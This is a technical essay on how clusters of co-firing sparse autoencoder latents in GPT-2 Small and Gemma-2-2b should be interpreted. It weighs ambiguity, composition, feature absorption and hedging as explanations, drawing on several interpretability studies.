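Plots of clusters often show arms radiating from a centre, or a triangle with one latent dominant at each corner. Unrelated latents produce the same shapes if they seldom fire together, so the shapes alone do not establish that a cluster represents a space of meanings, with pure cases at the extremes and mixtures between them.

Suppose each token activates exactly one of three unrelated latents, for football, recipes and computer code, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 4. On the raw axes, every token lies on one of three lines that meet at zero. The first two principal components of these strengths account for 89 percent of the variance, and plotting them shows the three lines as a star with arms 120 degrees apart. Dividing each strength by the token's total moves every token to a corner of a triangle, because no token is a blend of latents.

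*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) recounts how the psychologist Louis Thurstone described this pattern in 1947. He looked for "radial streaks" in plots of pairs of factors, the hidden variables that factor analysis infers from data. He wanted many points near the origin, many along the two streaks, and few anywhere else. Such streaks were, to him, evidence that the analysis had found the right individual factors. By that reasoning, a clean star supports interpreting the latents one at a time.

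Engels and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their definition of a multi-dimensional feature. If a model represented each dog breed as a separate corner of a simplex, with no tokens between corners, they would not count this as a true multi-dimensional feature, because it splits into simpler features that never occur together. They call this case a "mixture" in the statistical sense of data from several separate groups, which is nearly the opposite of a blend.

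More elaborate fitting does not remove the problem. Levinson fitted simplices to cluster contributions in Gemma-2-9B using AANet, a neural network that finds a few extreme points and describes every other point as a mixture of them. These extreme points are the simplex's corners. They are fitted to the data, so they need not match individual latents, and one cluster of six latents has three corners. Thirteen clusters passed Levinson's geometric screening, but so did three groups from a control in which latents were assigned to clusters at random. Real clusters passed more often, but a simplex shape alone could not distinguish them from chance groupings. Levinson therefore relies mainly on testing whether barycentric coordinates predict the model's next token better than the best single latent does.

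The tokens between the arms are more informative than those on the arms, but they can be interpreted in two ways. Strengths of (2, 2) might come from a text with two separate properties, such as a recipe that mentions football, or from a word whose meaning lies between two alternatives. The position is the same in both cases, so one has to read the text to tell them apart.

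## Blended activations on tokens with several readings

Words with several uses are good places to look for tokens that fall between two latents. Clarke and colleagues describe two in detail: "how" in GPT-2 Small and the possessive "'s" in Gemma-2-2b. In the plot for each, the corners correspond to distinct uses, and other tokens lie between them. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these blends may represent the model's uncertainty about which use is meant. The evidence is consistent with this explanation and with at least two others.

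### "How" in GPT-2 Small

The "how" cluster (number 787) has five latents, from the 24,576-latent autoencoder for layer 8. They fire mostly on the word "how", and the plot has three extremes:

- degree, as in "I think it shows just how difficult this issue is"
- manner, as in "to craft guidelines on how doctors can ethically use"
- questions, as in "How did you guys meet?"

One latent dominates at the extreme where "how" expresses degree, and another dominates at the extreme where it introduces a question. Two latents fire together when "how" expresses manner. Clarke and colleagues did not find a region for exclamations such as "How very interesting!"

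They then picked examples along the path from question to degree. In the middle of the path, the question and degree latents shared most of the activation strength, and the cluster's other latents fired weakly. Examples with several active latents seemed harder to classify. For instance, "How I train you" could belong to a question or a statement.

However, GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation on "how" depends only on that word and the ones before it. Someone who finds "how I train you" ambiguous has read three later words that had no influence on the latents. The listed examples suggest that capitalization and the preceding word did. All ten examples for the question latent have a capital "How" at the start of a sentence, and all ten for the manner latents have a preposition before "how", most often "on". Six of the ten for the degree latent have "just" before it. The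 grammatical labels fit less well. "How important are early" is a question about degree, and "conclusions about how much wetland methane" is among the manner examples although it concerns an amount. The left-to-right processing may also be why exclamations have no region of their own, since they open with "How" just as questions do and the words after it cannot affect the activation.

A blend on "how" may therefore mean that the preceding words leave several uses open. After "I'll show you how", the next word could be "to" or "much". The model has to predict that word, so representing both possibilities would be useful.

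### Possessives in Gemma-2-2b

The possessive cluster (number 4334, in layer 12) fires on the "s" after an apostrophe, or on the apostrophe itself, as in "sellers'". Three latents each dominate one corner of the plot. Clarke and colleagues interpret the corners as named people or groups ("Fisher's exact test"), generic people ("the sellers' promise") and inanimate or non-human things ("the square lattice's threshold"). From one corner to another, the first latent's strength falls roughly linearly as the second's rises.

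Most of this linearity comes from the plot itself. Each principal component is a weighted sum of strengths, so the strengths change at a roughly constant rate along a straight line between two corners. Only components left out of the plot can make them deviate. As with other triangular plots, the fact that some tokens lie between the corners is more informative.

The corner labels are again open to question. In one corner, all eight listed examples are on the letter "s", including "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals" as well as "Fisher's". In another, all eight are on an apostrophe. Four follow "plaintiffs", but two follow the names "Jones" and "Majors". So these two latents may partly distinguish "s" from an apostrophe rather than named people from generic ones. This difference cannot fully explain the activations, because each token is either "s" or an apostrophe, while the strengths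 change gradually.

Uncertainty is also a less plausible explanation here than for "how". The possessor comes before the "'s", so the model has already processed the word that usually determines which reading is correct. Exceptions include "Jordan's", which could refer to a person or a country.

### Three explanations of a blend

If a blend represents uncertainty, the model gives some probability to each reading, and the latents' shares follow those probabilities.

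Alternatively, the model may represent a single intermediate meaning. A company consists of people but is not a person, so "the company's profits" might belong between people and things even though its meaning is clear.

Or the dictionary may lack a latent for this use. The model might represent the use with a separate direction, which the autoencoder can only approximate by combining the nearest latents. The blend would then result from the gap in the autoencoder's dictionary, and the position between the corners might matter little to the model's computation.

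These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | The model's next-token predictions | Effect of a clearer lead-in | What the cluster contribution misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A mixture of those for each reading | One latent takes over | Nothing specific to the blend |
| Intermediate meaning | Suited to the in-between meaning | The blend remains | Nothing specific to the blend |
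| Missing latent | Suited to a separate use | The blend remains | A consistent direction for that use |

The two case studies do not distinguish between the explanations, because they include strengths, plots and example contexts but none of these measurements. More than one explanation could be true. For example, the model might be uncertain between two uses, one of which has no latent.

A wider dictionary might contain the missing latent, but using one as a test would give results that are hard to interpret. Clarke and colleagues point out that a large autoencoder might learn a separate latent for each ambiguous combination, although it would then lose the ability to weigh the readings against each other. A blend could therefore disappear even if it had represented uncertainty. They also think that clusters caused by ambiguity might grow with width, as more meanings get their own latents,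 and that puns and poetry might still need several latents at once. Their finding that clusters become smaller and rarer with width does not settle what happens to ambiguity clusters, because it pools clusters of every kind.

### Belief states in small transformers

There is better evidence that transformers can represent uncertainty as a position, but it comes from models trained on artificial data. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated their data with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state.

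The observer updates the belief state after every token. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the new one after token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The numerator keeps only the possibilities consistent with x, and the denominator makes the results sum to one.

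One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next, and an observer initially gives each a probability of one third. Suppose the first token is a 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit, so the observer now gives a probability of two thirds to a random digit coming next and one third to a fixed 0. If the second token is a 0, only a fixed 0 or a fixed 1 can come next, and the two are equally likely.

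The next token is now equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start. But the belief states are different, and so are the predictions further ahead. The token after next has a 75 percent chance of being 1, compared with 50 percent at the start. An observer who kept only the next-token prediction would lose this information.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose barycentric coordinates are the probabilities of the three states. Each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form an intricate fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to predict the belief states from its 64-dimensional activations. They found the same fractal in a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression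 on 20 percent of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

A second process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The full geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer might capture only part of such a belief state.

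If the possible uses of "how" are like hidden states, a token's position between two corners could represent the probability of each use. But these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three token types. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it. They also did not show that the transformers use the geometry to update belief states. Even where a model represents probabilities, an autoencoder's activation strengths need not be proportional to them. Levinson looked for such geometry in a model trained on ordinary text by searching for simplices in Gemma-2-9B.

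### Word vectors as sums of senses

A weighted sum of meanings can also arise without any uncertainty about a particular sentence. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, based on the words that appear near it across a large body of text. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that the vector for a word with several senses is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. For "tie", this gives

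v(tie) ≈ α₁v(clothing) + α₂v(drawn match) + …

Under one model of how text is produced, a word's vector is a linear function of its average context. The vector is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors for the word's senses, with weights proportional to how often each sense occurs. If three quarters of the occurrences have one sense, the contexts for that sense get three quarters of the weight in the average.

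They tested this by merging random pairs of unrelated words into invented ones and training new vectors. With ten invented words, the trained and predicted vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. With 30,000, which replaced about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7. For real words, they built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The cosine of the angle between a word's vector and the span of its sense vectors averaged between 0.72 and 0.76. In 300 dimensions, a random vector would usually be much farther from the span of a few others.

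They also recovered the senses with sparse coding, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, using about 2,000 directions in total and at most five per word. One of the directions for "tie" covered opera singers, apparently by mistake, while the others covered clothing, sports results and wiring.

The weights in these vectors reflect the whole body of text, so "tie" has the same vector in "he wore a tie" and "the match ended in a tie", although neither sentence is ambiguous. GPT-2 also starts every occurrence of a token from the same vector, before its layers add context. Part of a blend at layer 8 could be left over from that vector. If so, the blend should be weighted towards the token's most common use overall, even where the context favours another.

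Arora and colleagues also built a context-dependent vector. They estimated the probability of each sense given the word and its surroundings, then used those probabilities as weights in a sum. The sum represents uncertainty about a single occurrence of the word, but only because they designed it to.

In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) used invented words to compare ambiguous meanings with general ones. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories. Some invented words replaced two dissimilar words, such as "structalade" for "structure" and "marmalade". Others replaced two similar words, such as "papango" for "mango" and "papaya". For this comparison, they used models trained on text where only half the occurrences were replaced, so the original words also remained.

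They then compared sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" with versions that ended in one of the original words. The added word moved the activation at the end of the sentence towards the corresponding meaning for dissimilar pairs, mainly in the middle layers, but made no difference for similar pairs. When the sentence gave no clue, the ambiguous words leaned towards the more common original word, much as the older word vectors would.

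This is roughly the contrast between uncertainty that context can resolve and a general meaning that context doesn't change. The evidence for the general meaning is weaker, because "papango" was already so close to "mango" that a shift would be hard to detect. The experiment also did not use an autoencoder. A similar comparison using the "how" and possessive clusters would have to put the clue before the token, since later words cannot change the token's activation.

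### Autoencoders tested on ambiguous words

Two studies have tested whether individual latents distinguish a word's senses. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs. One of the other pairs contrasts the "space" in which astronauts walk with the "space" between someone's teeth. They checked whether the strongest latent on the word differed between the two sentences, which ideally would happen only when the meaning differed.

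Their results for publicly available autoencoders come out as follows:

| Model | Latent changed, same meaning | Latent changed, different meaning | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 28% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 26% | 30% | 52% |

Guessing would be 50 percent accurate. In GPT-2 Small, a change in the strongest latent is good evidence of a change in meaning, but most changes in meaning happen without one. In Gemma-2-2b, changes in the strongest latent are almost unrelated to changes in meaning.

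Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 60 percent with 6,144 latents to 67 percent with 49,152, then levelled off. At layer 6, accuracy was still rising slightly at 98,304 latents. ReLU did better than JumpReLU or TopK on a combined measure of precision and recall. However, most of these autoencoders had hundreds of active latents per token, compared with about 30 in those that Clarke and colleagues studied, so the ranking may not apply to theirs.

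The strongest latent distinguished different meanings more often from about layer 6 onwards. This may not hold for other models. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) describes earlier work in which the best layer for separating senses varied between model families. In Llama and Qwen models, the separation grew and then shrank in late layers. A blend found at one layer may therefore be absent at another.

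Looking only at the strongest latent is a serious limitation for studying blends. A change in strengths from (3.9, 0.1) to (2.1, 1.9) shifts the balance greatly but leaves the same latent strongest, while a change from (2.1, 1.9) to (1.9, 2.1) barely shifts the balance but makes a different latent strongest. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may not reflect the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole pattern of strengths.

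Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 words from a corpus with hand-labelled word senses and chose two clearly different senses for each. They examined every latent that fired regularly on a word, and counted it as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its average strength differed between them by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer, 18 to 32 percent of active latents were sense-blind in GPT-2 Small and 19 to 36 percent in Pythia-410M. One GPT-2 latent was sense-blind for 232 different words and fired on nearly half of all inputs.

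Dictionary width made little difference at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the layer with the "how" cluster. The sense-blind share was 17.7 percent with about 32,000 latents and 22.4 percent with about 128,000. This is broadly consistent with the levelling-off at layer 4. It also suggests that wider dictionaries will not supply a clean latent for each sense, although it does not show what happens to any particular blend.

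Sense-blind latents are not necessarily a fault. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret many of them as responding to the word itself, whatever it means. Such a latent could be central to a cluster in which other latents mark the sense. Part of a blend would then represent the word rather than competing meanings.

Both tests can also miss a sense that depends on the ratio between two latents. For example, two latents might have strengths (3, 1) and (9, 3) on two tokens with one sense, and (2, 1) and (8, 4) on two tokens with another. The first latent is the strongest on all four tokens, so the strongest-latent test finds no difference. Each latent's average differs between the senses by less than 0.3 standard deviations, so both count as sense-blind. Yet the ratio of the first latent to the second is 3 for one sense and 2 for the other, so it separates the senses perfectly.

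## Combinations that mark quantity, position or a modified meaning

Several latents may fire on the word "how" because the earlier words allow more than one use of it. Clarke and colleagues attribute a second group of clusters to composition, in which the token's meaning is clear and each active latent seems to supply part of it. The alternative is a local code, with a separate latent for every meaning. For a pack of playing cards, a local code would need 52 latents, with one active per card, while a compositional code would need 17 (four for the suits and 13 for the ranks), with two active per card.

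The compositional examples involve quantities, positions in a web address and differences in spelling. They might show how the model represents these things, or only how an autoencoder with too few latents encodes them.

### From "some of" to "all of"

Cluster 4740 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of the patron saints". Its hub is active on every example, and the "some of" and "all of" latents are two of its spokes.

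For phrases between "some of" and "all of", the relative strength of these two latents shifts with the quantity. The "some of" latent is stronger on "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger on "almost all of".

Uncertainty probably doesn't explain this, because the model has already read "many" or "almost all" by the time it reaches "of". These phrases either have intermediate positions in the model or have their own directions, which the dictionary lacks.

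The evidence for the continuum consists of averages. Clarke and colleagues grouped the examples by searching the surrounding text for set phrases, then averaged each latent's strength within each group. The averages put the groups in a sensible order, but they don't show how reliably the strengths identify the quantity on a single token. They also don't show that the balance between latents is needed, because the strength of the "all of" latent alone would give the same order if it rose steadily from "some of" to "all of".

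The groups that overlapped most were "one of" and "one of" with a number, as in "one of the three". Clarke and colleagues suspect that their labelling missed some numbers far from the token. A simpler reason to expect overlap is that the number in "one of the three" comes after "of", so it cannot affect the activation at "of".

A similar cluster also appears at layer 18. In a layer 12 autoencoder of the same width but with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster of five latents with much more distinct categories. Both autoencoders reconstruct the same activations, so how much the latents blend depends partly on the autoencoder. The sparser one uses fewer latents per token, and it may divide a continuum in the model into steps.

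Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a formula for a related trade-off. They consider a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear under fruit, with k members active at once. The autoencoder can use k separate latents or a single latent for the whole family. The single latent wins when the sparsity penalty λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

Here α measures how much of each member the family direction leaves out. The formula follows from comparing the loss for separate latents with the loss for a single latent. Separate latents leave no error, so their loss is kλ. A single latent leaves an error of kα², so its loss is λ + kα². With two active members and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.5. At a penalty of 0.4, the loss is 0.8 with two latents and 0.9 with one, so the two fire together. At 0.6, it is 1.2 with two and 1.1 with one, so the family collapses into one latent. In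 this idealised case, changing the penalty can create or remove a cluster while the model stays the same.

### Position in a web address

The position cluster (number 125) has five latents from the 24,576-latent autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They fire mainly on the string of characters after the slash in social media links, such as the "e2zNEIdX" in a Twitter address. Most tokens in these strings are one or two characters long.

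Clarke and colleagues plotted the single-character tokens by distance from the start of the string. Tokens only one character apart separated in the plot, although the strings are about ten characters long. Four of the latents are active over different stretches of the string. The fifth mostly detects lower-case letters.

If the four position latents only switched on and off over overlapping stretches, they could distinguish seven zones: four where one latent fires alone and three where neighbours overlap. Distinguishing ten positions would also require using how strongly each one fires, and it is unknown whether those strengths are accurate enough. Clarke and colleagues proposed training classifiers to predict position from the latents and, separately, from the model's own activations, but left this for future work. Most tokens are so short that the token and character counts rise together,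 so the latents might track tokens rather than characters.

Later work on other models makes a graded code for position more plausible. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires a count of the characters so far. They found that the model represents the count along a curve in a low-dimensional space and a family of sparse features divides up the curve. They compared the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes open-model autoencoder latents whose responses rise to a peak at one position and then fall.

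A hill-shaped response explains why two latents can say more than one. Suppose two latents have these strengths at seven successive positions:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A strength of 2 in the first latent could mean position 1 or position 3. The second latent distinguishes them, because its strength is 0 at position 1 and 2 at position 3. Each of the seven positions has a different pair of strengths, although neither latent alone distinguishes all seven.

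Reading such latents separately can hide what they do. T-Tech found that automatic labels often missed their role in counting. A label based on a latent's strongest examples might mention web addresses, but one has to compare weak and strong activations within the same string to see that the latent marks position.

### Days of the week and a modifier

The weekday cluster (number 3240) is in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small and has seven day latents and a hub. In its plot, the days form a ring in calendar order, like the circle Engels and colleagues found.

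The ring does not require spokes to combine, because each spoke fires only on its own day. The strengths alone cannot easily explain the order of the days. If seven latents never fire on each other's days and have similar strengths, the raw strengths put every pair of days equally far apart, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Chance would produce the right order around a ring about once in 360 tries, so the order probably has another source. The spokes may fire very weakly on neighbouring days, or the decoder directions may have affected the plot. Engels and colleagues used those directions in their plots, and Clarke and colleagues also suggest that a latent's direction encodes its relation to the other days.

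The hub provides better evidence of composition. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a leading space is part of the token, so "Monday" and " Monday" are separate tokens with separate vectors. The days form three concentric rings. The outer ring contains tokens with a space, the middle ring those without one, and the inner ring others with a space, including abbreviations such as " Mon". Only the day's spoke is active on the outer ring, while the spoke and the hub are about equally active on the middle ring. Clarke has since estimated that each is then roughly half as strong as the spoke is alone.

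The spokes identify the day, and the hub modifies it. Together, the seven spokes and the hub can distinguish 14 tokens, the seven days with and without a space. A spoke's activation strength alone would not be enough, because a moderately active Monday latent might indicate either "Monday" without a space or an abbreviation.

Someone looking at the hub alone would probably mistake it for a second Tuesday latent, because its top examples are mostly "Tuesday". Clarke and colleagues conclude that its role becomes apparent only within the cluster. That is true if researchers look only at the top examples, but sampling the hub's weaker activations would also reveal other days without a leading space. "Day names without a leading space" is a good label for a single latent. The cluster helps researchers find this label, but that doesn't mean it has to replace the latent as the unit of analysis.

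The meaning of the spoke's strength is less clear. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it reflects certainty, because the Friday latent fires more strongly on " Friday" than on " Fri". But the latent is in layer 0, where a token's vector contains little beyond the token's identity and position. The latent may fire less on " Fri" simply because the vector for " Fri" only partly resembles the one for " Friday".

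The same layer has several similar clusters. The months form two rings, and a hub again marks names without a leading space. In other clusters, the hub's activity separates British from American spellings ("-ise" and "-ize"), words ending in "-ist" from those ending in "-ism", or the singular from the plural of words such as "German". These distinctions all concern the form of a word, as one would expect so early in the model. Each has only two values, so the balance between hub and spoke does not have to vary continuously to express it.

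### Number words and ordinals

The clusters for numbers are irregular, although numbers would seem well suited to a compositional code. Cluster 1370, in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, covers number words but leaves out "one" and digits. Two of its latents change in strength with the size of the number, which is closer to a graded scale than to a combination of separate parts. Clarke and colleagues found no other cluster in the layer that separated the words more cleanly, and they could not explain why the model handles numbers differently from positions in a web address.

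Cluster 511 in layer 21, for ordinal words, mixes both kinds of code. The lower ordinals have fairly specific latents. From about "fourth" or "fifth" onwards, the words no longer separate clearly in the plot, and the remaining differences depend on how strongly one latent fires, or perhaps on its strength relative to another.

Word frequency may explain the change. "First" is far more common than "seventh", so a latent for "first" improves the reconstruction of many more tokens. Separate latents for rare ordinals improve reconstruction less, so an autoencoder with a limited dictionary may cover them with a few shared ones. In that case, the switch from a local to a graded code would reflect the training text more than the model.

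A word's frequency can also distort a latent's label. Three latents in the cluster have "first" among their strongest examples, so they look like duplicates. On the prompts with equal numbers of each ordinal, only one responded most strongly to "first". The other two responded about equally to all the ordinals. Their top examples probably featured "first" because it occurs so often.

These and the weekday hub are the clearest cases in which interpreting latents one at a time leads to a mistake. The weekday spokes are more typical, since Clarke and colleagues found that most latents in their clusters remained interpretable on their own.

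### Does the autoencoder create the composition?

Clarke and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own interpretation, which is that latents may fire together because the autoencoder is too small to have a more specific one. A small autoencoder might have one latent for "red" and another for "circle", while a larger one has a latent for "red circle". Similarly, a larger autoencoder might have a latent for each position in a web address. The position cluster would then be a product of the autoencoder's size and might not reflect composition in the model.

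*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes the same effect with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can represent every combination with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each contributes a strength of 1, a blue square needs a total strength of 2 in the smaller dictionary. A single "blue square" latent with a unit-length direction needs a strength of only 1.41. Both the L0 and the L1 penalty therefore favour the nine combined latents when the dictionary has room for them.

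They found signs of this in autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the layer with the "how" and position clusters. When they inserted latents from a wider autoencoder into a narrower one, some improved the reconstruction and so contained new information. Others duplicated information the narrower autoencoder already captured. Some of these duplicates resembled several of its latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent.

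A second autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, used about four of its own 2,304 latents to describe each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. Many of the parts resembled latents in an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. However, the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the wide dictionary's latents are not just sums of simpler ones.

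Wide autoencoders can also hide real composition. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) generated data from two pairs of features. Each example contained one feature from each pair, such as a colour and a shape. They used a small network to compress the examples into two dimensions, then trained an autoencoder on the result to see whether it would recover the four features. It usually learned the four combinations instead, whatever the learning rate or L1 penalty strength. Even when three quarters of the examples contained only one feature, the autoencoder did not reliably find the original four.

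The toy model makes merging unusually easy, because its four features, in two pairs, form only four combinations. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 features but 100 combinations, each of them rare. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the true features in such cases. Still, their experiment shows a bias against learning the parts separately, which makes it more surprising that Clarke and colleagues found compositional clusters.

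A narrow dictionary may split a single feature of the model into parts, and a wide one may merge features that the model keeps separate. Either effect is consistent with clusters becoming smaller and rarer in wider dictionaries. Leask and colleagues doubt that any one width gives the correct set of units and recommend choosing the width that suits the task.

An ordinary decoder only adds directions, which also limits what co-firing latents can express. *PolySAE (2026)* gives the example of "Starbucks", which such a decoder can represent with "star" and "coffee" latents, but these cannot distinguish the company from a star and some coffee that happen to appear together. The paper proposes a decoder with extra terms for interactions between latents.

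### Feature absorption

Composition would be easier to detect if latents always fired when their features were present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that they often don't. Their subject is a hierarchy, in which a child feature appears only when its parent does. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word starting with S. An autoencoder could fire two latents on "short", one for the initial letter and one for the word. It can save a latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and switching the general latent off. The reconstruction is just as good. This is feature absorption. (Zhang and colleagues use the term differently, for a whole family collapsing into one shared direction.)

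They first produced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When one feature (the child) could appear only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent contained the sum of both directions. The other two features, which remained independent, were unaffected.

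The same thing happens in language models. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b, one latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on " short". A latent for "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it is about five times as active on " short" as the general latent is on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model became much worse at identifying the word's first letter. The effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, so the component was responsible.

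"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language model autoencoder it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Because of absorption, two features can always occur together in the model while their latents never fire together, so co-firing counts would miss the relationship. Some of the decline in co-firing as autoencoders get wider may therefore come from absorption rather than from latents becoming more independent.

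Absorption may also be partial, with the general latent firing weakly beside the specific one. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that the metric misses these cases, because it counts absorption only when the general latents don't fire at all and one other latent clearly takes over. On a plot, partial absorption would look like a hub whose activation falls when certain spokes are active. A researcher might mistake the changing balance for a change in meaning, although the sparsity penalty had caused it.

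Clarke and colleagues suggest that "one" is missing from the number cluster because of absorption. The latent for "one" may have absorbed the general direction for number words, so the latents for other numbers need not fire. This would explain why its direction is close to the probe for number words. But the "one" latent is closer to its probe than any other latent is, whereas the "short" latent was much less aligned with its probe than the general latent was. Another possible explanation is that "one" was the most common word in the probe's training examples, which would make the probe lean towards "one".

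### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Narrow dictionaries avoid some absorption but have the opposite problem, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent will include part of the other feature.

In their simplest hierarchical example, an autoencoder with a single latent is trained on two features, a parent and a child, whose directions are perpendicular and of length one. The child appears only when the parent does, in 20 percent of those cases. An ideal latent would represent the parent alone, but the trained latent also included the child's direction, with about a quarter of the parent's weight.

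A short calculation gives nearly the same number. If we ignore the biases and use the same direction for encoding and decoding, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products between features. When the parent is present, that matrix is

M = [1, 0.2; 0.2, 0.2]

A latent that represents only the parent misses the child in a fifth of cases, for an average squared error of 0.20. Tilting the latent toward the child, along the leading eigenvector, reduces the error to 0.15. This direction gives the child 0.24 times the parent's weight. Every reconstruction then has some error, but the large errors shrink by more than the small ones grow. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the latent already fires whenever the child is present.

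Hedging can occur without a hierarchy, because positive and negative correlations between features can also distort the latent. The toy model from *Sparse but Wrong* showed a similar distortion, but a low L0 caused it rather than a narrow dictionary.

*Feature Hedging* also measures the effect in Gemma-2-2b at layer 12, the layer with the quantity and possessive clusters. It adds 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continues training, and checks how far the old decoder directions shift along the new ones. For comparison, an identical autoencoder trains on the same text without the added latents. The shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was smaller in wider ones but still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, adding a latent for stylesheets in web pages changed an existing latent for "rel", the attribute that links stylesheets and other files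 to a page. The old latent lost part of the new one's direction, as expected if it had included part of a feature missing from the original dictionary.

Hedging can make two latents fire together without any composition. In a toy model with 20 features and five latents, one feature has no latent of its own but is always present when either of two others is. An autoencoder trained on this data, with the same directions in its encoder and decoder, adds part of that feature to the latents for the other two. Both latents then fire weakly when that feature appears alone. A plot would place such a token halfway between the two latents, although neither of their features is present.

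The blend of "some of" and "all of" could arise in a similar way if the dictionary had no latent for "most of". Several missing directions might explain why the balance differs between "many of" and "almost all of", but a single one would not.

Absorption and hedging leave different traces. The last row of the table is an inference from how each works.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few for all the features |
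| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Relationship required | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Gets worse with | Greater width | Smaller width |
| Encoder and decoder | Affected differently | Affected alike |
| Likely effect on co-firing | Hides real co-occurrence | Adds misleading co-firing |

No width avoids both problems. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* describes a design intended to reduce absorption by training a nested series of dictionaries. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages them to represent general features. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. In the hedging paper's toy model, which has one parent feature and three child features, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the outer one's weight in training made the two distortions almost cancel, leaving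 nearly correct latents. According to the same paper, one setting probably won't work for every feature in a language model.

### What a hub-and-spoke graph can show

Clarke has suggested that composition and ambiguity produce different patterns of co-firing, which might let researchers identify a cluster's type from its graph without reading the examples. Compositional clusters tend to have a hub and spokes, while in clusters caused by ambiguity almost every latent is linked to every other. The position cluster is an exception because it appears to be compositional but has no hub, and Clarke regards the connection between structure and function as unsettled.

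The exception makes sense if the graph mainly shows which latents exclude each other. The day latents exclude each other, so only the hub connects them. Position latents cover overlapping stretches of a string, so they can link directly without a hub. When a word is ambiguous, the latents for several readings may fire together, which also produces many direct links. The graph doesn't show why the latents overlap.

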